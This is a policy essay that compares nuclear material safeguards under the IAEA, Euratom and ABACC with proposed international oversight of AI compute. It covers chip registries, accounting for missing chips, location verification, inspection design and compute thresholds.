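INFCIRC/153, which the IAEA published in 1972 as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, requires each state to run its own system of accounting for nuclear material. The state must divide its plants into "material balance areas", each with its own account of opening stock, additions, withdrawals and closing stock. Operators must keep records for at least five years, and their measurements must meet the latest international standards or be of equivalent quality. These duties are the same in every comprehensive agreement.

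A government can largely decide how to organise its safeguards work, and can assign it to a nuclear regulator, a separate office or a regional body. The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) mainly calls for the authority to be independent and have legal power to act. That power matters most under the Additional Protocol, because the authority needs a legal right to obtain information from other ministries. For example, the education ministry may oversee fuel-cycle research at universities while another ministry oversees uranium mines.

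Inspections also vary by country. The IAEA studies how each country could obtain material for a bomb and sets its technical objectives accordingly. A country with an enrichment plant can expect different inspections from a country with one research reactor, although their agreements are nearly identical.

### From a fuel plant to Vienna

Suppose a plant making reactor fuel receives a batch of enriched uranium on 3 March. The operator weighs it, takes a sample and records the batch number, the composition, the date and the balance area it came from. This data goes to the national authority, which checks it for errors and gaps, puts it in the agreed format and sends the IAEA an inventory change report. The report is due within 30 days of the end of the month, so the agency may not learn of the delivery until 30 April. After each physical stocktaking, a second report compares the books with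 what is in the plant.

The agency then compares the reports with the plant's own records. Its inspectors can measure the material independently, watch the operator take samples, obtain duplicates and test the instruments' accuracy. They can also attach seals and install their own equipment where the subsidiary arrangements allow it. INFCIRC/153 requires the agency to make full use of the national system and avoid unnecessary duplication, but the agency's verification must include its own measurements. One efficient method in the IAEA guidance is to recheck a random sample of the national inspectors' findings.

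A delay of nearly two months is tolerable for uranium, which a state needs time to turn into a weapon, but it would be much too long for compute. Between 3 March and 30 April, about 500 H100-equivalents running at 40% utilization could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues. A cluster of 100,000 of them could do it in about seven hours. Preventing a violation would require a licence and advance notice, because monthly accounts could expose it only afterwards.

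### Inspectors from Luxembourg and from next door

The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), created by a 1957 treaty, is one of two regional bodies that operate between national authorities and the IAEA. It has its own inspectors, who work for the European Commission and are based in Luxembourg. Operators in the EU report directly to the Commission, under regulations that bind them without any national legislation, and the Commission passes the figures to the IAEA. Since 1992, Euratom and the IAEA have shared equipment and divided tasks to avoid repeating each other's measurements.

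Euratom can also punish companies. Its treaty lets the Commission warn an operator, withdraw financial or technical assistance, put the operator under outside administration for up to four months, or take away its nuclear material. In 1990 the Commission put Advanced Nuclear Fuels, a company with a plant in Lingen, Germany, under outside administration after enriched uranium left for the United States without the proper declaration. The Court of Justice upheld the decision in 1993.

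The IAEA has never had Euratom's power over private firms. That power depends on member states having already accepted that law made in Brussels applies directly to their residents. Neither the United States nor China is likely to accept this from a world body. But within the EU, the arrangement would work well for overseeing compute, since the Commission could collect declarations from data centres in 27 countries and send them on in one format.

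Argentina and Brazil set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) in 1991, when neither belonged to the NPT and each had an enrichment programme that worried the other. Argentine inspectors visit Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors visit Argentine ones. The two countries and ABACC then brought in the IAEA through a four-party agreement, and the IAEA still draws its own conclusions. The joint American and Chinese inspections that Scher and colleagues propose resemble ABACC more than the IAEA. However, Argentina and Brazil had civilian governments that wanted to end their nuclear rivalry, and they created ABACC only after several years of visits and joint declarations.

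### Unequal duties

A state's obligations depend on its status under the NPT and on how much nuclear material it has.

| Arrangement | Which states | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive safeguards agreement | NPT members without nuclear weapons | All nuclear material in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive agreement with a small quantities protocol | NPT members with little or no nuclear material | The same material, with many of the detailed procedures suspended |
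| Voluntary offer agreement | The five nuclear-weapon states in the NPT | Civilian facilities that the state offers, from which the IAEA selects some |
| Item-specific agreement | India, Pakistan and Israel | Listed facilities, material and equipment |

The voluntary offers began as a concession to commercial rivals. In 1967, Japan and the European Community's members without nuclear weapons objected that the draft NPT required safeguards only for states without such weapons, according to the American Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*. They feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. In response, the United States offered to open its own civilian plants to inspection, except those with direct national security significance. Its agreement entered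 into force in 1980.

Item-specific agreements follow the IAEA's older rules. They forbid any military use of the listed items, whereas comprehensive agreements exempt naval fuel, but they cover nothing else in the country. They also do not explicitly require a national accounting system, though the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, considers this requirement implied.

A compute limit would have to reverse this order and place the heaviest duties on the United States and China, which have most of the advanced chips. If they offered only a selection of their data centres for inspection, the limit would have almost no effect. Whether they would accept these duties is a political question, but the rules for everyone else also have a technical weakness, as the small quantities protocol showed.

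### The states with nothing to declare

The IAEA introduced the small quantities protocol in 1971 to spare states with very little nuclear material unnecessary paperwork. A state qualified if it had no material in a nuclear facility and stayed below certain limits, including ten tonnes of natural uranium. The IAEA estimates that a state could eventually make one bomb from roughly that amount. The original text did not require states to report these small holdings to the IAEA, according to the UN News article *UN atomic watchdog strengthens safeguards against diversion of nuclear material*. The protocol also suspended inspections, so the IAEA could not easily check whether a state still qualified.

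In June 2005, the Board agreed that this was a weakness. Three days after that meeting opened, Saudi Arabia signed a protocol with the old text, according to the Arms Control Association. On 20 September, the Board decided to keep the protocols but change them, according to an IAEA document. States would have to send an initial report on all their nuclear material and provide early design information for any planned facility. The agency regained the right to inspect, and states with an existing or planned facility could no longer have a protocol.

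The IAEA said at the time that the old text was in force in 76 states. The Board could not change it for them, so each state had to accept the new version by exchanging letters with the agency. Saudi Arabia still had the old text at the end of 2020, and this kept the IAEA from verifying the design of reactors there, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*. Saudi Arabia gave it up only at the end of 2024, and more than a dozen other states still had it that year.

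Most countries have few advanced AI chips, and a compute treaty would probably excuse them from monthly reports. But a country could acquire a large number of chips much faster than it could build its first nuclear reactor. In 2024 xAI, by its own account, installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in a building in Memphis in 122 days. Even members with few chips should therefore file an initial count, announce planned data centres and admit inspectors from the first day. The exemption from monthly reports should end automatically when a state passes the treaty's threshold.

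### How a treaty reaches a company

For a compute treaty to work, each member would need a law that defines which chipmakers, cloud providers and developers have to report. The law would have to make it an offence to file a false report or run an unlicensed cluster, and give officials the right to enter premises and send company data abroad.

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how long national implementation can take. The United States ratified it in April 1997, Congress passed the implementing law in October 1998, and American chemical companies did not begin filing their declarations until 2000. A three-year delay would span several generations of AI models, so negotiators should make national legislation a condition of joining. The American law also requires the government to obtain a warrant if an owner refuses to let inspectors in.

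Under the new law, an operator that wants to build, for example, a data centre with 20,000 H100-equivalents in a member country needs a licence before the chips arrive. In its application, the operator states where the building is, who owns it, how much power it will draw, which chips it will contain and how the network connects them. The national authority sends a summary to the oversight body, much as a state sends the IAEA the design of a new plant. The licence requires the operator to admit national and international inspectors.

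Once the site is running, the operator declares every month which chips have arrived, left or failed, and which customers have carried out training runs above 10²² FLOP. At 40% use over 30 days, the whole site performs

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A forbidden run of 10²⁴ would use less than 5% of that total, so it could go unnoticed even in accounts that are 95% accurate. National auditors would therefore have to check more than the total. They could compare serial numbers with the manufacturer's sales records, electricity use with the declared workload, and customers' bills with the job logs. A customer who kept thousands of linked chips busy for weeks would need to explain what the chips were being used for.

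The international inspectors then test the national audit. If 5% of the 20,000 chips were missing or altered, a random check of 60 would find at least one of them about 95% of the time. If only 1% were missing or altered, the same check would detect the problem less than half the time, and the inspectors would need to check about 300 chips for 95% confidence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) also describes a remote check, in which an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to random chips. A chip that responds late may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the work. But the test works only on chips that the operator has declared idle, since a chip serving ordinary customers might also respond late.

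### What regulators could already demand in late 2026

The EU is closest to having the necessary powers. Under the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must document how much compute and time the training took, and must give the record to the European Commission on request. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine developers that break these rules. The Act also applies to foreign companies that place models on the European market. *International AI Institutions* calls this kind of rule extraterritorial regulation.

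A separate EU energy rule requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their power use every year. Five hundred kilowatts can power about 400 H100s, which is 25 times the cluster size at which Scher and colleagues want monitoring to start. Officials could use the energy reports to find large sites, but not to identify the chips inside, because the reports do not list them.

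The United States had a rule that came closer to what an oversight body would need. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, required companies to report training runs and the largest computing clusters, and it called for identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud providers. No federal requirement as broad has replaced it. California can require safety frameworks and incident reports from developers, and the Commerce Department has licence applications for chip exports, but neither source would give officials a full count of the chips in the country.

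China requires providers of public generative AI services to register them and pass a security assessment before launch. The assessment mainly covers training data and model outputs, and models used only within a company are exempt. Planning authorities also review the energy use of large data centres before construction. The Chinese government could probably obtain everything in the imagined operator's file, since companies there cannot easily refuse its requests. Sharing that file with foreigners would be a much larger change than collecting it.

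None of this applies to military computing. The EU's AI Act excludes systems built exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions (2026)* finds comparable exclusions across its sample. The rules for such systems are often unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether a rule is secret or does not exist. An authority that took its powers from civilian AI law would also be unable to oversee these systems.

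### Inspect the data centre or certify the government?

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would grow out of national regulation. Governments would first evaluate new models and agree on common safety standards. The agency would then monitor whether companies followed those standards. It would begin with published documents and remote checks, and later move to trial inspections at the largest data centres. States whose rules the agency had not certified would lose access to advanced chips. The plan builds partly on Biden's order, which has since been revoked.

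*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions and leave national regulators to oversee firms and projects. It would assess whether a country's rules meet the international standard and whether the country enforces them. Members would ban imports of goods that incorporate AI from uncertified countries and could withhold specialised chips from those countries. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack write that a few major players could start the scheme and that the trade rules would give others a reason to join.

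Neither Belfield's plan nor that of Trager and colleagues includes a compute ceiling. Belfield's agency is meant to promote frontier AI as well as make it safe, and Trager and colleagues' plan excludes military and intelligence systems. Either body could enforce a ceiling if its members added one to its standards.

Belfield contrasts an agency that monitors projects, like the IAEA, with an organisation that monitors jurisdictions, though he calls the difference a spectrum. The IAEA is nearer the middle of that spectrum than he suggests. It sends inspectors to weigh uranium, but it also signs agreements with governments, receives its reports from national authorities and draws a conclusion about each state as a whole.

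Trager and colleagues take the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) as one of their models. By January 2025 ICAO had carried out audit activities in 187 countries, or 97% of its members. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* explains that auditors judge a government's safety oversight by eight "critical elements", which include aviation law, qualified staff and the handling of known problems. Other governments impose the penalties. In 2021 the American aviation regulator found that Mexico fell short of ICAO's standards, and Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until 2023.

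Canada scored 64 out of 100 in a draft ICAO audit, down from more than 95 in its previous report in 2005, according to Travel Industry Today's *POOR MARKS FOR FLIGHT SAFETY*. If a rich country's oversight can decline that far between reports, a certificate is weak evidence of current oversight. Governments can also put off their audits. An ICAO working paper invited ICAO's assembly to urge members to stop asking for postponements without a compelling reason.

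Aviation can tolerate this because one badly supervised airline does not make the others unsafe. But a single large training run in a certified country would defeat the purpose of a compute limit. Certification might be enough for countries with a few small clusters, but at the largest sites the oversight body would need to check the chips itself. *International Institutions for Advanced AI (2023)* describes this as the more intrusive option. The import ban also looks impractical now, because so many products incorporate AI that a ban on one country's goods could amount to a general embargo. Withholding chips would be a narrower penalty and easier to apply.

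### Weak regulators and foreign owners

Any certifier would need to distinguish a working regulator from one that exists only on paper. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026 (2026)* grades governments partly on their capacity to enforce AI rules across borders. Its indicators include whether a country's accreditation body has joined an international recognition arrangement and whether the government has signed an AI cooperation agreement with another state. The data come from public searches, which can show that a document exists, but a compute body would also need to know how many inspectors a regulator employs, what they have found and whom the regulator has punished.

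Small countries could share a regional inspectorate, as EU members do under Euratom. Where national auditors remained weak, the international body could do more of the checking itself. INFCIRC/153 already requires the IAEA to take account of how effective each state's system is. Even a well-funded American or Chinese regulator with all the necessary experts, though, might hesitate to report a company that its government regards as a national asset.

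It can be hard to tell which country's regulator is responsible for a data centre. An American company may own one in Malaysia and rent it to a developer in Singapore. INFCIRC/153 covers nuclear activities in a state's territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere, and a similar clause for compute could make all three governments responsible for the same cluster. Each might then leave the work to the others. A clearer rule would require the host country to report the chips and the developer's home country to report the training run, so that the oversight body could match the two reports.

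The international body would also have to add up the compute that different countries report for the same run. If a developer split a run of 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP equally among three countries, each government would see only 4 × 10²³ FLOP and find nothing wrong. No national audit would reveal the total, which is a good reason to have an international body. Developers would need to give each run a single identification number and use it in every declaration.

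Governments may also resist rules that give another country's regulator power over their industry. Bernabei and colleagues report that France's AI Commission complained that Biden's order would reinforce American dominance by slowing AI development abroad. Inspections would be easier to defend if they were done in the name of an international body, under a law passed by the host country's parliament.

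### Trade secrets

INFCIRC/153 limits the IAEA to the minimum information it needs and forbids it from sharing what it learns with other states or companies. A state can keep especially sensitive designs on its premises and let inspectors read them there. It can also ask for a separate balance area around a secret production step, so that inspectors measure what goes in and out without studying the process. It can object to individual inspectors, though the Board may step in if repeated refusals obstruct inspections.

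In 2004, Brazil put panels around the centrifuges at its enrichment plant in Resende, saying it had to protect their design. After months of negotiation, the IAEA accepted a procedure that left most of each machine hidden but let inspectors see the pipes and connections and follow the uranium. A data centre could offer similar access. Inspectors would count the chips, read the operation counters and check the network cables, but would not see the training data or the code.

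Belfield expects strong resistance to inspections, and notes that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against them under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s. American companies might also worry that an inspector would pass information to China, and Chinese companies might worry that one would pass information to the United States. Belfield would limit physical checks to randomly chosen chips or racks in the largest clusters.

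Bernabei and colleagues suggest that firmware on the chips should collect only limited information, such as snapshots of a model's weights (the numbers it has learned in training) or whether a training run has passed a compute threshold. A threshold signal reveals one fact about a run, but anyone with a full snapshot can copy the model, which may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. The chip could instead record a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the weights that can't be used to reconstruct them. Inspectors could later ask the developer for the matching file and examine it on the developer's premises.

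## Could a registry of AI chips work like the accounting of nuclear material?

National auditors and international inspectors can notice a loss only if they have a list of what should be there. For uranium and plutonium, that list is the accounts that operators keep and the IAEA checks. The compute supply registry that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose would be the equivalent list for AI chips. Chips are far easier to count than plutonium, but there are millions of them and companies trade them as ordinary goods. Even if less than one per cent were unaccounted for, the missing chips could be enough for a very large training run.

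### How the nuclear accounts balance

The operator closes the account of each material balance area by stocktaking. Suppose an area opens the year with 120 kilograms of plutonium. Over the year it receives 500 kilograms and ships 470. The books now show 150 kilograms. The operator then stops work, measures everything on hand and finds 147. The missing three kilograms are "material unaccounted for", or MUF. The US Department of Energy (DOE), in *Material Unaccounted for*, writes the equation as

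MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE,

where PB is the opening stock, X the additions, Y the removals and PE the closing stock. The 147 kilograms then become the opening stock for the next period.

Besides recording deliveries, the operator must add the plutonium that a reactor creates and subtract both the plutonium that decays into other elements and the waste that nobody can reuse. If two areas record different amounts for the same shipment, the gap is entered in the books as a shipper/receiver difference. In the example from the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary, the shipper declares 100 kilograms in a drum and the receiver measures 95, a difference of five kilograms.

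Rokkasho, a Japanese plant that separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel, provides a real example of nuclear material accounting. The plant began 2007 with 737 kilograms of plutonium, separated another 1,880 during test runs and ended the year with 2,612, according to CNIC, a Japanese citizens' group that monitors the nuclear industry. The first two figures add up to 2,617, so small entries for waste, losses and unexplained differences must account for the remaining five kilograms.

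How much a discrepancy matters depends on the form of the material. At a power reactor, the fuel consists of sealed, numbered assemblies, so material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero. Any other figure means someone has made a mistake or removed an assembly. In a plant that dissolves fuel or presses powder, material sticks to pipes and every measurement is slightly off, so the IAEA expects some MUF even when nobody has taken anything. Its standard figure for the uncertainty of a whole balance is 0.2% at an enrichment plant, 1% at a plant that separates plutonium, and 25% at a store of mixed waste.

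### How much is a bomb's worth, and how soon must inspectors notice?

The IAEA cannot track every gram, so it plans inspections around the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make one bomb. It also sets a time limit for detecting that such an amount is missing. The amounts below are current, but the time limits come from the IAEA's 2001 glossary.

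| Material | Significant quantity | Time limit for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | The same amounts | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The limits roughly follow the time a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a weapon. The IAEA estimates seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three weeks for pure plutonium oxide and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. The agency accepts longer limits in countries where it has concluded that nothing is hidden.

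Moore (2025) argues in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that a significant quantity is not the minimum needed for a bomb, though people often describe it that way. The US Department of Energy uses four kilograms of plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. Moore points out that if the IAEA also adopted four kilograms, it would have to inspect about twice as often, which its budget does not allow. The IAEA's figure therefore depends partly on technical considerations and partly on what member states will pay for.

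A compute body would have more trouble with a threshold than the IAEA has had. The physics of plutonium doesn't change, and the IAEA's figure of eight kilograms has stood for decades. A compute threshold would have to fall every few years as algorithms improved, and each reduction would require money for more inspections.

### When one per cent is thirty bombs

The Rokkasho plant was designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing several tonnes of plutonium. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) uses the plant to show where the accounts fail. Eight kilograms is about 0.1% of the plant's yearly plutonium, but the measurement error is about 1%, so the accounts could miss a loss of that size. Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group critical of plutonium fuel, but the arithmetic does not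 depend on his views.

If nobody takes anything, the yearly MUF still scatters around zero, and its standard deviation is about 1% of the throughput. Inspectors who want no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm must set the alarm at 1.645 standard deviations. A real loss has to be larger than that, because measurement error can also hide part of it. To trigger the alarm 95% of the time, the loss must exceed the threshold by another 1.645 standard deviations. The smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect is therefore

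E = 3.29 × δ × A,

where δ is the relative measurement error and A is the plutonium processed between two stocktakings. Marvin Miller of MIT estimated in 1990 that E for Rokkasho would be 246 kilograms, more than 30 significant quantities. This implies a yearly throughput of about 7,500 kilograms and a standard deviation of about 75. The theft of eight kilograms would shift the result by a tenth of one standard deviation. Even if the operator emptied and measured the plant every month, which no commercial plant would do, and the error shrank in proportion, E would still be about 20 kilograms.

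The IAEA once had a relaxed standard based on what its measurements could achieve. It seems to have dropped that standard by 1991, and Lyman suspects that the change hid an embarrassing weakness.

Discrepancies in nuclear material accounts have taken years to resolve. At a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, the plutonium unaccounted for had grown to about 69 kilograms by 1994. The operator believed it was dust inside the sealed boxes where staff handle plutonium. An instrument built to measure the dust had an uncertainty of about 15%, or ten kilograms, so the IAEA could not rule out that enough plutonium for a bomb was missing. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the boxes open, but the operator refused until a campaign group made the dispute public. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment, and by November 1996 the unexplained amount was below ten kilograms.

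A pipe at the British plant Thorp leaked liquid containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium, more than 20 significant quantities. Nobody had stolen anything, but the first warning came only in March 2005, about eight months after the leak began, when the plant's safeguards department noticed that a shipper/receiver difference in the accounts looked wrong.

A thief trying to carry 200 kilograms out of Rokkasho would also have to get past other safeguards. *Safeguarding reprocessing plants* describes how the IAEA combines accounts with cameras, seals, design checks and monitoring of operations. Inspectors also use near-real-time accountancy, which estimates the balance while the plant is running. According to *Meeting timeliness requirements in reprocessing plants*, the agency has applied such methods since late 1990. These measures work best if engineers plan for them. In *Lessons Learned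 in International Safeguards*, Ehinger and Johnson (2009) recall that under the old 180-day deadline, inspectors had to fit their instruments into a finished building. A data centre is built much faster, which is a reason to decide during the licence application where inspectors can read chips and seal doors.

### What the registry would record

A registry must define which chips it covers. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a working group of technical agencies and chip-producing countries to set a performance threshold using benchmarks such as MLPerf, an industry test suite. But benchmark results depend on software as well as hardware, and manufacturers choose which chips to submit. Published specifications would be a more stable basis for the threshold. Either way, companies will design chips that fall just below it, as Nvidia did with the H800 and H20 for successive American export rules.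 The registry could therefore also cover weaker chips when they are bought in bulk, such as ten thousand gaming cards delivered to one address.

Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to start with: Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. He notes that goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list have between six and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in the AI supply chain have no more than three. Reports from the six would cover most of the world's AI chips when they are made. They would not cover Huawei, which makes China's leading AI chips, or the server makers, distributors and smaller cloud companies through which chips tend to go missing. Reporting by the six would be a sensible pilot, but it would not be enough to support an international limit.

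Each chip's entry would list its serial number, model, speed, factory, date of manufacture, owner, location and declared use. The oversight body would compare these entries with the factory's output logs, customs and shipping papers, and the data centre's inventory.

Suppose a factory log and customs papers both show 40,000 chips for a customer in Malaysia, but the customer's data centre has installed only 37,600. The other 2,400 may be spares or in repair, or someone may have sold them. At the Rokkasho reprocessing plant, inspectors would know only the size of such a gap in kilograms, but a chip registry would give them 2,400 serial numbers, and they could ask to see each chip. The customs papers would need more detail, however, because most AI chips cross borders inside finished servers, and a customs form usually gives a description and a value without listing the chips.

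Commerce already produces much of the evidence a chip registry would need. Ehinger and Johnson describe how the first IAEA inspections of a reprocessing plant, at West Valley in New York in 1969, built on checks that customers had demanded. The plant had to account to each power company for the plutonium recovered from its fuel, because money depended on it, and the companies sent independent agents to watch the measurements. The IAEA later developed its procedures from theirs. A company that pays tens of thousands of dollars for each AI chip likewise counts the delivery and keeps the serial numbers for the warranty.

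The count is least reliable inside the chip factory. Each silicon wafer has room for about 60 chips the size of an H100, but many turn out to be defective, and nobody knows exactly how many work until testing is over. Suppose a factory processes 10,000 wafers and reports that 60% of the 600,000 chips work, when the true share is 65%. It could then keep 30,000 unregistered chips, almost enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days.

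A chip factory is therefore more like a reprocessing plant than a data centre is, and its operator should have to account for failed chips as well as good ones. Auditors can also check the number of chips against the parts used to make them. An H100 needs five stacks of a special memory that only a few companies make, so a factory that hid 30,000 chips would also have to explain 150,000 missing memory stacks. But the registry would not cover an undeclared factory, so Al Ramiah and colleagues want the same body to track the machines that make advanced chips, including the lithography systems that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light.

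### Following a chip after the sale

A record made at the factory soon goes out of date unless someone updates it. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore add a chain of custody, in which every transfer of a chip goes into a central database. Belfield proposes making the last recorded holder responsible for a chip that disappears, which would give each company in the chain a reason to check its customers. The buyer should have to confirm each transfer, because otherwise a seller could escape responsibility by inventing a buyer.

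The IAEA glossary lists ways in which a state might hide a diversion, and most of them would work for chips.

- An operator can overstate what it has thrown away. The owner of a data centre could report working chips as broken.
- An operator can borrow material from another plant for the day of the inspection. Racks of chips would fit in a truck.
- An operator can replace missing items with dummies. A chip looks much the same whether or not it works.

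Owners could most easily hide missing chips by reporting them as broken, because so many chips do break. Meta reported that during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips caused 148 interruptions and faults in the chips' memory caused another 72. Not every fault destroys a chip, but if owners discarded even 1% of ten million chips a year, they would write off 100,000, and a few thousand false entries would be hard to spot. The international body could require owners to return dead chips to the manufacturer or let an inspector watch their destruction. Inspectors could also visit all of an owner's sites in a country on the same day, so that the owner couldn't cover a shortage at one site with chips borrowed from another.

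In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with diverting servers with Nvidia chips to China, and alleged that the group had put out dummy servers for inspectors to see. In a case announced in December 2025, involving at least $160 million worth of chips, the Justice Department said that workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. A serial number on a sticker is therefore not enough to identify a chip. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a cryptographic identifier in the chip's hardware or linked to its firmware. An inspector's device would send the chip a random number, and only the genuine chip could return it with the right signature.

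Nobody knows how many chips smugglers move. In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's chips had entered China in the three months after the United States tightened its controls that spring. These are rough estimates because smugglers hide their trade. Even so, 140,000 chips would be more than four times the number needed for a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

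Those chips left the legal market through resellers and front companies. A chain of custody would have recorded who held them at each step, which would help investigators prosecute the last holder but would not recover the chips. A government that wanted the chips could also protect the people who imported them. Al Ramiah and colleagues would therefore cut off unregistered chips from firmware updates and technical support. This would inconvenience smugglers, but old firmware keeps running, and a skilled operator might manage without support for the length of a training run.

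### Checking where a chip is

Between audits, a chip can show roughly where it is by answering a message. A server at a known place sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the server measures how long the answer takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away, or 1,500 if the owner has a link that carries signals at the full speed of light.

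Belfield writes that if a chip that should be in Europe had ended up in China, its answer would come a few microseconds late. The delay would in fact be much longer, and so easier to detect, because 8,000 kilometres of cable adds about 40 milliseconds each way.

A quick answer proves that the chip's key is nearby, because an owner can delay an answer but cannot make it travel faster than light. A slow answer proves very little, since the delay could come from a congested network rather than a smuggled chip. The method is also too coarse for some important borders. It can distinguish Frankfurt from Shanghai, but not Hong Kong from Shenzhen, or Singapore from the data centres just across the water in Malaysia. It also depends on the key staying inside the chip. If an engineer can extract the key, a cheap computer in the right city can answer while the chip works elsewhere.

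Some owners also keep chips off the internet for good reasons. The registry could require an inspector to visit these chips in person, which would be affordable for a bank's few hundred chips but much less so for a country that disconnected all of its data centres.

American politicians have taken up the idea as a way to enforce export controls. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a companion bill in the House of Representatives. As introduced, the bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export, and exporters would have to report chips they learn have been diverted or altered. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended exploring location verification. Congress had not passed the bill by the end of 2025, and it will lapse if it is still pending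 when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

Even if it became law, the bill as introduced would apply only to exported chips. Most of the world's advanced AI chips are in the United States, and enforcing a compute limit would require listing them on the same register as other countries' chips. Congress has shown much more interest in tracking American chips abroad than in letting foreign inspectors ask about those at home.

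Technology for locating AI chips is further along than the law. In May 2025 Reuters reported, citing two sources, that Google already tracked the location of AI chips in its own data centres for security reasons. In December 2025 Nvidia described monitoring software that customers can choose to install, and Reuters reported that the software could estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. The feature was due first on Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. The software can help owners find stolen racks, but it is optional, so smugglers will not install it.

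Countries setting up an international registry would also have to decide who runs the servers that check chips' locations. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, and referred to American calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Chinese operators are unlikely to accept a location check that depends on an American company's servers, and American officials would be just as wary of Huawei's. The oversight body could run its own servers in several countries and publish the software, so that both governments could confirm that it collects only the chips' locations.

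### Fifty thousand missing chips

Suppose the registry lists ten million H100-equivalents. Even if inspectors can account for 99.5% of them, 50,000 will be missing. That is enough for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which takes about 32,000 chips running for 90 days at 40% utilization.

The figure of ten million is illustrative, and the real stock is larger. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the AI chips sold worldwide amounted to more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and that the total was doubling about every seven months. If that pace continued, the stock would have reached 35 to 40 million by autumn 2026, and half a per cent of that would be nearly 200,000.

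The danger from missing chips depends on how many are missing and on the compute limit. Under the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in the MIRI drafts, even a small number would matter.

| Missing H100-equivalents | Share of 10 million | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | 0.003% | 90 days | 25 years |
| 3,200 | 0.03% | 9 days | 2.5 years |
| 32,000 | 0.3% | 22 hours | 90 days |
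| 50,000 | 0.5% | 14 hours | 58 days |

The table gives a rough equivalent of the significant quantity. With a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP and 90 days to detect a violation, the significant quantity is about 32,000 chips, and a good registry might reveal the loss of that many. With a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, it is about 320, or one chip in 31,000. No register of millions of traded goods is likely to be that accurate. The body would then have a detection goal that its accounts could not meet, as the IAEA did at Rokkasho, and would face the same temptation to adopt an easier one.

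In some ways, the comparison makes the registry look worse than it would be. Most of the 50,000 missing entries would probably turn out to be typing errors, late reports and boxes in a warehouse. Plutonium for one bomb also fits in a suitcase, while 50,000 chips are hard to use discreetly. The missing chips would be in many hands, and to use them for one training run, somebody would have to collect them, connect them with fast networking equipment and supply some 60 megawatts of electricity.

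An inspector looking at 50,000 unexplained entries can't tell the harmless ones from the rest, and checking them all would take a large staff. IAEA inspectors treat any inconsistency in the records as a discrepancy, but only one that involves a significant quantity or more counts as a possible anomaly, a sign that someone may have diverted material. A compute body could similarly leave small gaps to national regulators and investigate any owner, reseller or country whose gap reached a set threshold. It would also need to add gaps together, since a buyer could gradually take 300 chips from each of a hundred resellers.

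The frequency of checks could vary with the size of the site. It would take 320 missing chips three months to break the lower limit, so a quarterly count would be enough. With 50,000 chips it would take 14 hours, which is too fast for any schedule of visits. At the largest sites the body would need to monitor the chips constantly with seals, cameras and electronic roll calls, as the IAEA does where plutonium flows continuously.

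### Chips sold before the registry began

If a registry opened in 2027, tens of millions of H100-equivalents would already be in use. Some of these chips have changed hands several times, and owners of smuggled chips have good reason not to report them.

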